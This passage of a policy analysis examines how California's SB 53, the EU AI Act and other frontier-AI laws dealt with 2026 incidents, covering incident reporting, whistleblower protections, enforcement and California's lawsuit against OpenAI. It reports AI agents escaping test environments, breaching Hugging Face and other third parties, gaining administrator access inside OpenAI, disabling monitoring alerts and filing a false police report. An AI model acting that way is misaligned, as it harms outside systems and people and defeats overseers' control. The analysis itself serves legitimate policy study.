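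No compute-triggered duty required OpenAI to tell Australia. Developers report to Cal OES or the AI Office, and neither SB 53 nor the Code requires them to notify the victim. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries under an agreement. For victims, though, prompt notice matters most, because they may need to close a security hole or warn the people whose data is at risk.

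### Which disclosures did the law cause?

California's law, SB 53, apparently prompted none of these disclosures. Cal OES said this about the Hugging Face case, and Mission Local reported that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or DseWiki cases either. By the same reasoning, it would not cover the Medicare incident unless someone was hurt. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

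The EU duty plausibly caused three private disclosures: OpenAI's and Anthropic's briefings in July and OpenAI's report on DseWiki. Telling the AI Office about an incident is new for both companies, because the office had no such role before the AI Act.

No AI law required the public announcements, but OpenAI made its announcement five days after Hugging Face had published evidence of the attack. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute arguing that governments can't rely on "hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information". The known cases support his argument, because in most of them an outsider had been harmed and could have noticed. An incident that stayed inside a company's own network might never become public.

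There may be many incidents that aren't public. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint gives one side's account, and a "loss of control" could be anything from a trivial escape to a serious attack. Even so, only a handful of OpenAI's incidents are public. KQED noted in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI doesn't show that they had no incidents.

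### Would a wider definition have worked better?

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks on 3 August.

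That definition would clearly include the Hugging Face breach and probably Anthropic's three incidents. It would include the Medicare incident if the agents could have reached confidential records. DseWiki is doubtful because the agents mostly wrote messages on a public site. The definition would exclude an attack on the developer's own systems, since there is no third party. The attorney general alleges that a swarm of OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. Such an incident would be a clear warning about loss of control, but OpenAI's wording would not require the company to report it to the state.

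Arnold and Llerena want broader reporting, covering any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. Their main objection to the current definition is that a developer cannot tell whether an event is reportable until it knows things an investigation is supposed to find out, such as whether agents were being deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe had increased.

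If one company can lose control of its agents 80 times, a broad definition could send Cal OES hundreds of reports a year, most of them unimportant. Arnold and Llerena answer that a short report takes little work, that the state could accept periodic summaries of the milder cases, and that regulators could narrow the rules as they learn which events matter. This seems better than the present arrangement, but it depends on Cal OES having people who can read the reports. Singer and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that California still has to decide how to sort incident information.

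Cal OES's first public summary is not due until 2027, and it will cover only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. If none of the 2026 incidents met the definition of a critical safety incident, the total could be zero.

### Whistleblower channels

Employees may know about incidents that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects some employees ("covered employees") from punishment for warning about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. In a retaliation case, once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the warning.

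Large developers must also report to their officers and directors at least quarterly on what comes through their anonymous internal channel, excluding any officer or director the employee has accused. The quarterly report is probably the newest part for most companies, because few had described anything like it in their frameworks. Outsiders can't see it, because SB 53 requires companies to tell their staff about these rights but not to publish the channel's rules.

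This makes it hard to list policies that exist because of SB 53. The best candidate is still Anthropic's noncompliance policy of December 2025. OpenAI had already published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, so that policy can't be a result of SB 53.

Critics focus on the definition of a covered employee, which includes only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments removed contractors, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law also leaves out consultants, outside auditors and many ordinary employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. Excluding contractors is serious because AI companies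 often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the act's narrow definition of a covered employee matters mainly when someone wants to report a danger that breaks no law. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 added many new legal requirements. An engineer with no safety duties is therefore protected when reporting that the company failed to disclose a critical safety incident, misled the public about catastrophic risk or broke its own framework.

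The Hugging Face breach fits that description if Cal OES is right that it was not reportable. An OpenAI engineer outside the safety teams who told the attorney general about it would have been protected only with reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken a rule, such as one in its framework. Believing that the breach was dangerous would not have been enough. The standard is fairly generous because it protects reasonable mistakes about the law, but a nervous employee might not want to risk a career on it. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53, although the employee can also sue for damages.

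In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider, including contractors. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had recommended such a channel in July 2025. Members of the public have fewer options, because the AI Office's general complaints form requires a name and doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers.

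No public account of the 2026 incidents credits a report made through any of these channels, though a confidential report would leave little trace. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employee reports, also anonymised.

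## What difference did late or absent enforcement make?

Incident reports and whistleblowers' warnings can change a company's behaviour only if an authority acts on them. By December 2026, there was no public record of a fine under any of the compute-triggered laws. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, but under much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

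### The enforcement record

| Rules | Duties began | Power to penalise began | Public enforcement by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | January 2024, with the first survey | None in the order | None before the revocation in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Binding requests for information from late August 2026; no known fine |
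| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | No known action under the act itself |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | The same dates | Not yet possible |

In the EU, a provider that skipped its Article 55 tests in November 2025 would have broken the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it. The Commission had also promised that, for the first year, it would assume good faith from signatories of the Code of Practice that hadn't yet carried out every commitment.

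Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate, and require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It used the mildest of these powers in late August, when it sent its first binding requests for information. A request does not imply wrongdoing, but a company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of its turnover. There is no public sign of a formal finding against any developer since then, which is unsurprising after about four months.

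**California.** Attorney General Rob Bonta could have enforced SB 53 from its first day, and only he can seek its civil penalties. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gave him an early opportunity, but his office would not say whether it was investigating. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a justification for every material change to their frameworks, and Zhu found none for xAI's June 2026 revision. Bonta has taken no known action over that revision, which is harder to explain because he would need little technical evidence to pursue it, although he may have asked xAI about it privately.

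SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed this out in November 2025 and quoted Governor Newsom's comment that the bill "does a little, not enough". The group predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That prediction held up in 2026, when a watchdog group raised the Codex dispute and the public learned of the agents' attacks from Hugging Face, Reuters and the companies.

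The state was also still preparing to enforce the law. Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" only in late 2025, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A year later, Singer and colleagues still described which companies to cover as a choice California faced. An investigator would need to settle that question before almost any other.

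The New York and Illinois laws did not yet bind developers in 2026, so they could have changed practice that year only if developers prepared for them early. Early preparation is very hard to detect because a framework written for California's law would also meet most of the New York and Illinois requirements. The clearest signs would be practices that only the later laws require, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours or hiring an auditor who meets Illinois's independence rules.

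The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026 do not look like preparation for the Illinois audit. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but Anthropic first chose Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. METR's arrangement comes closer because METR accepts no payment, though its team is assessing risk more broadly than a compliance audit would.

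### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. His office had been investigating since at least early September and had served a subpoena in October.

California Attorney General Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it removed protections from its experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but that passage does not name the policies.

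His second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which means it harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers other people's computer systems more than it benefits society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on any of this.

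CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major developer has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. His point about other companies is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed breaches of their own. But it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. Misleading them would be unlawful even if every competitor had done the same.

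The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. If the Commission received the kind of answer Bonta describes to a binding request, it could fine the company for the answer alone.

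Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Using a disclosure as evidence is normal, but it gives other developers a reason to publish less. The Code of Practice's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing doesn't cover a public blog post or bind a California court.

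The suit also suggests that California will act against companies its budget depends on. Investors put $366 billion of venture capital into the state's AI industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus.

### Why did the state use older laws?

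The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance section, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. If the internal policies Bonta mentions include OpenAI's published framework, he is close to alleging a breach of SB 53 without suing under its penalty clause.

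Bonta may have chosen older laws over SB 53 for several reasons, the simplest being that they offer better remedies. The Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 53 as authorising civil actions for penalties scaled to the severity of the offence. A fine would not make OpenAI test its models differently, but the order Bonta is seeking would.

Deception may also be easier to prove under the older Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments to SB 53 exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company could argue that it honestly believed its testing environment was secure. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that the company knew it was false.

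SB 53's other duties would have been difficult to enforce. Cal OES had already told legislators that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, so a claim that OpenAI failed to report it would have contradicted another state agency. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would have depended on a framework the company designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Bonta would also have needed details of OpenAI's internal decisions, which he says the company refused to give him.

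SB 53 was written for frontier developers, but it was not the obvious law to use in the first major case about one losing control of its models. It mainly governs what companies publish and report, and Bonta's main complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests. Bonta can still add claims later, so his choice of law isn't conclusive evidence that SB 53 is weak.

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, had made the same choice a few days earlier when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cite the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, including a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Their choice of law is weaker evidence about SB 53, because the act gives outside groups no right to sue over a developer's safety practices.

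### The letter from fifteen states

Other states had acted before California. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They warned that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, "including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes". None of their states has a compute-triggered law in force or due to take effect.

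They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including anything about earlier intrusions by its models and about staff who had recommended more safeguards. They also told the company not to punish whistleblowers and to stop internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show it could run them responsibly.

This last demand conflicts with the approach of the compute-triggered laws. The EU's Code calls for realistic tests of cyberattack skills, and OpenAI's July test was roughly of this kind. A developer that stopped such tests to satisfy the 15 attorneys general could have trouble complying with the Code, and would know less about its models. A developer can meet both demands only if it can run dangerous tests in an environment that is actually sealed, which OpenAI had failed to do.

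The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that it contains 16 requests, some of which reuse the letter's wording, and that the state wants the names of everyone who raised a safety concern. Investigators need witnesses, but employees may be less willing to put a concern in writing if they expect a state prosecutor to get their names.

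General consumer law therefore reached OpenAI faster than any law written for frontier AI. The letter came 13 days after OpenAI announced the breach. But consumer laws are seriously limited as a way to improve safety practice, because they usually apply after something has gone wrong or a company has misled people, and they don't specify in advance which tests a developer must run or what it must write down.

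### How large were the penalties?

The size of the EU's maximum fine depends on a company's revenue, which private companies rarely confirm. Meta is a better example because it reports its results to investors. Its 2025 revenue was about $201 billion, and a fine in 2026 would be based on the previous year's figure:

- **EU:** 3% × $201 billion ≈ $6 billion.
- **California:** $1 million for each violation, which is about 0.0005% of revenue. Meta takes in that much every three minutes or so.

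California would have to prove about 6,000 violations of SB 53 and win the maximum penalty for each to match the largest possible EU fine. The gap is smaller for smaller companies, but it remains even for one that only just exceeds California's $500 million revenue test, because the EU's maximum is never below €15 million.

A company deciding whether to comply should also consider how likely it is to be fined. For Meta, a 1 in 6,000 chance of paying the EU's maximum fine would have the same expected cost as the certainty of paying California's $1 million for a violation. But before August 2026 there was no chance of an immediate EU fine, so California's penalty was briefly the stronger deterrent.

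These are maximums, and actual fines are usually well below them. The Commission must weigh how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and a company can challenge a fine in court. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, which may worry companies more than a fine.

The $2,500 penalty in the OpenAI suit looks trivial beside either figure, but the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 or so losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be:

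80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This is less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted each misleading communication as a violation, 400 of them would be enough to reach $1 million against one defendant. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications. So the older law could cost a company with hundreds of millions of users far more than SB 53 could.

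California nearly had stronger penalties. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation involving a hypothetical model that cost $500 million in compute. SB 53 originally set a maximum fine of $10 million, which is less than Meta's revenue for one hour.

Fines are also only part of what companies could lose. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in a November 2026 filing that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. A company that believes this and expects to be held liable already has a much stronger reason for caution than any of these penalties.

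### Federal pressure on the state laws

Developers also had to consider whether the state laws would survive. In November 2025, some members of Congress tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta and about 35 other attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, arguing that states must be free to use existing laws and write new ones (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

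On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

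Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53 eight days after the order, and xAI renamed its own framework later that month. States also continued to legislate. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the same day that Anthropic published its framework, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Developers might have waited if they had expected the order to defeat SB 53, but writing a document costs a large company very little, so they could comply while still expecting the law to fall. The order could have had more effect on spending that only a lasting law would justify, but there is no public evidence either way.

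Federal opposition may have had a less visible effect on enforcement. A fine under SB 53 would give OpenAI, and perhaps the Justice Department, a reason to challenge the act in court. A suit under the Unfair Competition Law is harder to describe as state regulation of AI, since that law covers every business in California. Bonta has not given this as a reason for his choice, but a cautious prosecutor would have considered it. All 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August are Republicans, which suggests that using general laws against AI companies is less politically divisive than passing new ones.

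According to CSIS, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as states increasingly agree on using safety frameworks to regulate it. Federal pressure therefore seems to have done little to stop states from passing laws, and its effect on how strictly states enforce them is still unclear.

### Did companies comply before anyone could penalise them?

There is good evidence that developers responded to approaching legal deadlines, at least on paper. Anthropic published its Californian framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and xAI published its own two days before. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework about nine weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and xAI adopted the Code's terms about a month before. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission about their July incidents shortly before that date.

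OpenAI's new document, which appeared in May, serves both California and the EU. SB 53 had already been in force for almost five months by then, so the approach of the Commission's enforcement powers better explains the timing, although OpenAI has not said so.

A likely reason for this early compliance is that anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. A missing one would be embarrassing and easy to prove, and writing one takes little effort. It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a company tested thoroughly or monitored its agents properly, so a company that cut corners there would run less risk of punishment. The size of the penalty doesn't seem to explain much of the early compliance, since companies also met California's deadline, where the maximum fine was tiny.

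This would also explain why the laws had less visible effect on costly practices. OpenAI's agents were misusing other people's systems in May and June 2026, while the company was bound by both SB 53 and the AI Act. If the threat of enforcement had made OpenAI monitor its tests more closely, it might have noticed the misuse sooner. But the EU's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so this is evidence more about weak enforcement than about strong penalties.

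### Was the rest left to voluntary choice?

Much of the change in developers' safety practice happened without enforcement. Nobody made Anthropic and OpenAI promise to embed outside evaluators, and nobody has publicly penalised a company for the vaguer frameworks of 2026. On 16 September, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its agents. Reuters reports that the company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The framework goes much further than SB 53's narrow reporting duty.

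It may be too generous to call that change voluntary. By mid-September, 15 states had threatened OpenAI with legal action, Alabama had served a subpoena and California had opened an investigation. OpenAI was also getting a lot of bad publicity. It is impossible to tell how much each mattered, but the threat of enforcement under general laws was at least as immediate as any threat under the compute-triggered laws.

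OpenAI also had a binding agreement with California that did not depend on compute. When Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he obtained security commitments that included an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report. Such a contract can be more specific than a statute, but it binds only one company, and the state could negotiate it only because OpenAI needed its approval.

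The evidence that enforcement was weak is strongest in California, where the Attorney General had the power to act throughout 2026 and had both a disputed release and an unexplained revision to act on. EU enforcement is better described as late. Companies had a date after which breaking the rules would become expensive, and several changed their documents before then.

### Is it too soon to tell?

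State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought in February 2026 that it was too early to judge the law, which was then in its second month. Official information is not available yet. Cal OES and the Attorney General need not publish their first yearly reports until 2027, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. The EU has given providers until August 2027 to bring older models into line, and the first audits in Illinois are due later still. No developer has received a large fine under these laws, so there is no evidence of how a developer would respond to one.

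More time will not settle everything, though. Another year of enforcement would not change the definition under which Cal OES considered the Hugging Face breach unreportable, and more investigators would not let the Attorney General enforce a promise that a company has left out of its framework.

State officials also seem unwilling to wait any longer. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, California recommended new legislation with safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These measures would fill some gaps in SB 53, which lets each developer choose its own standard.

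Wiener's view had changed by September. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in defending the bill, which Newsom had vetoed. Still, the audits and shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required would at least have given the state more to enforce.

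On 3 September, Wiener and other lawmakers called for a pact among frontier developers to slow down. The group included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, and the author of the Illinois act. None of the three authors' laws lets a state order a slowdown, so the lawmakers had to ask the companies to agree to one.
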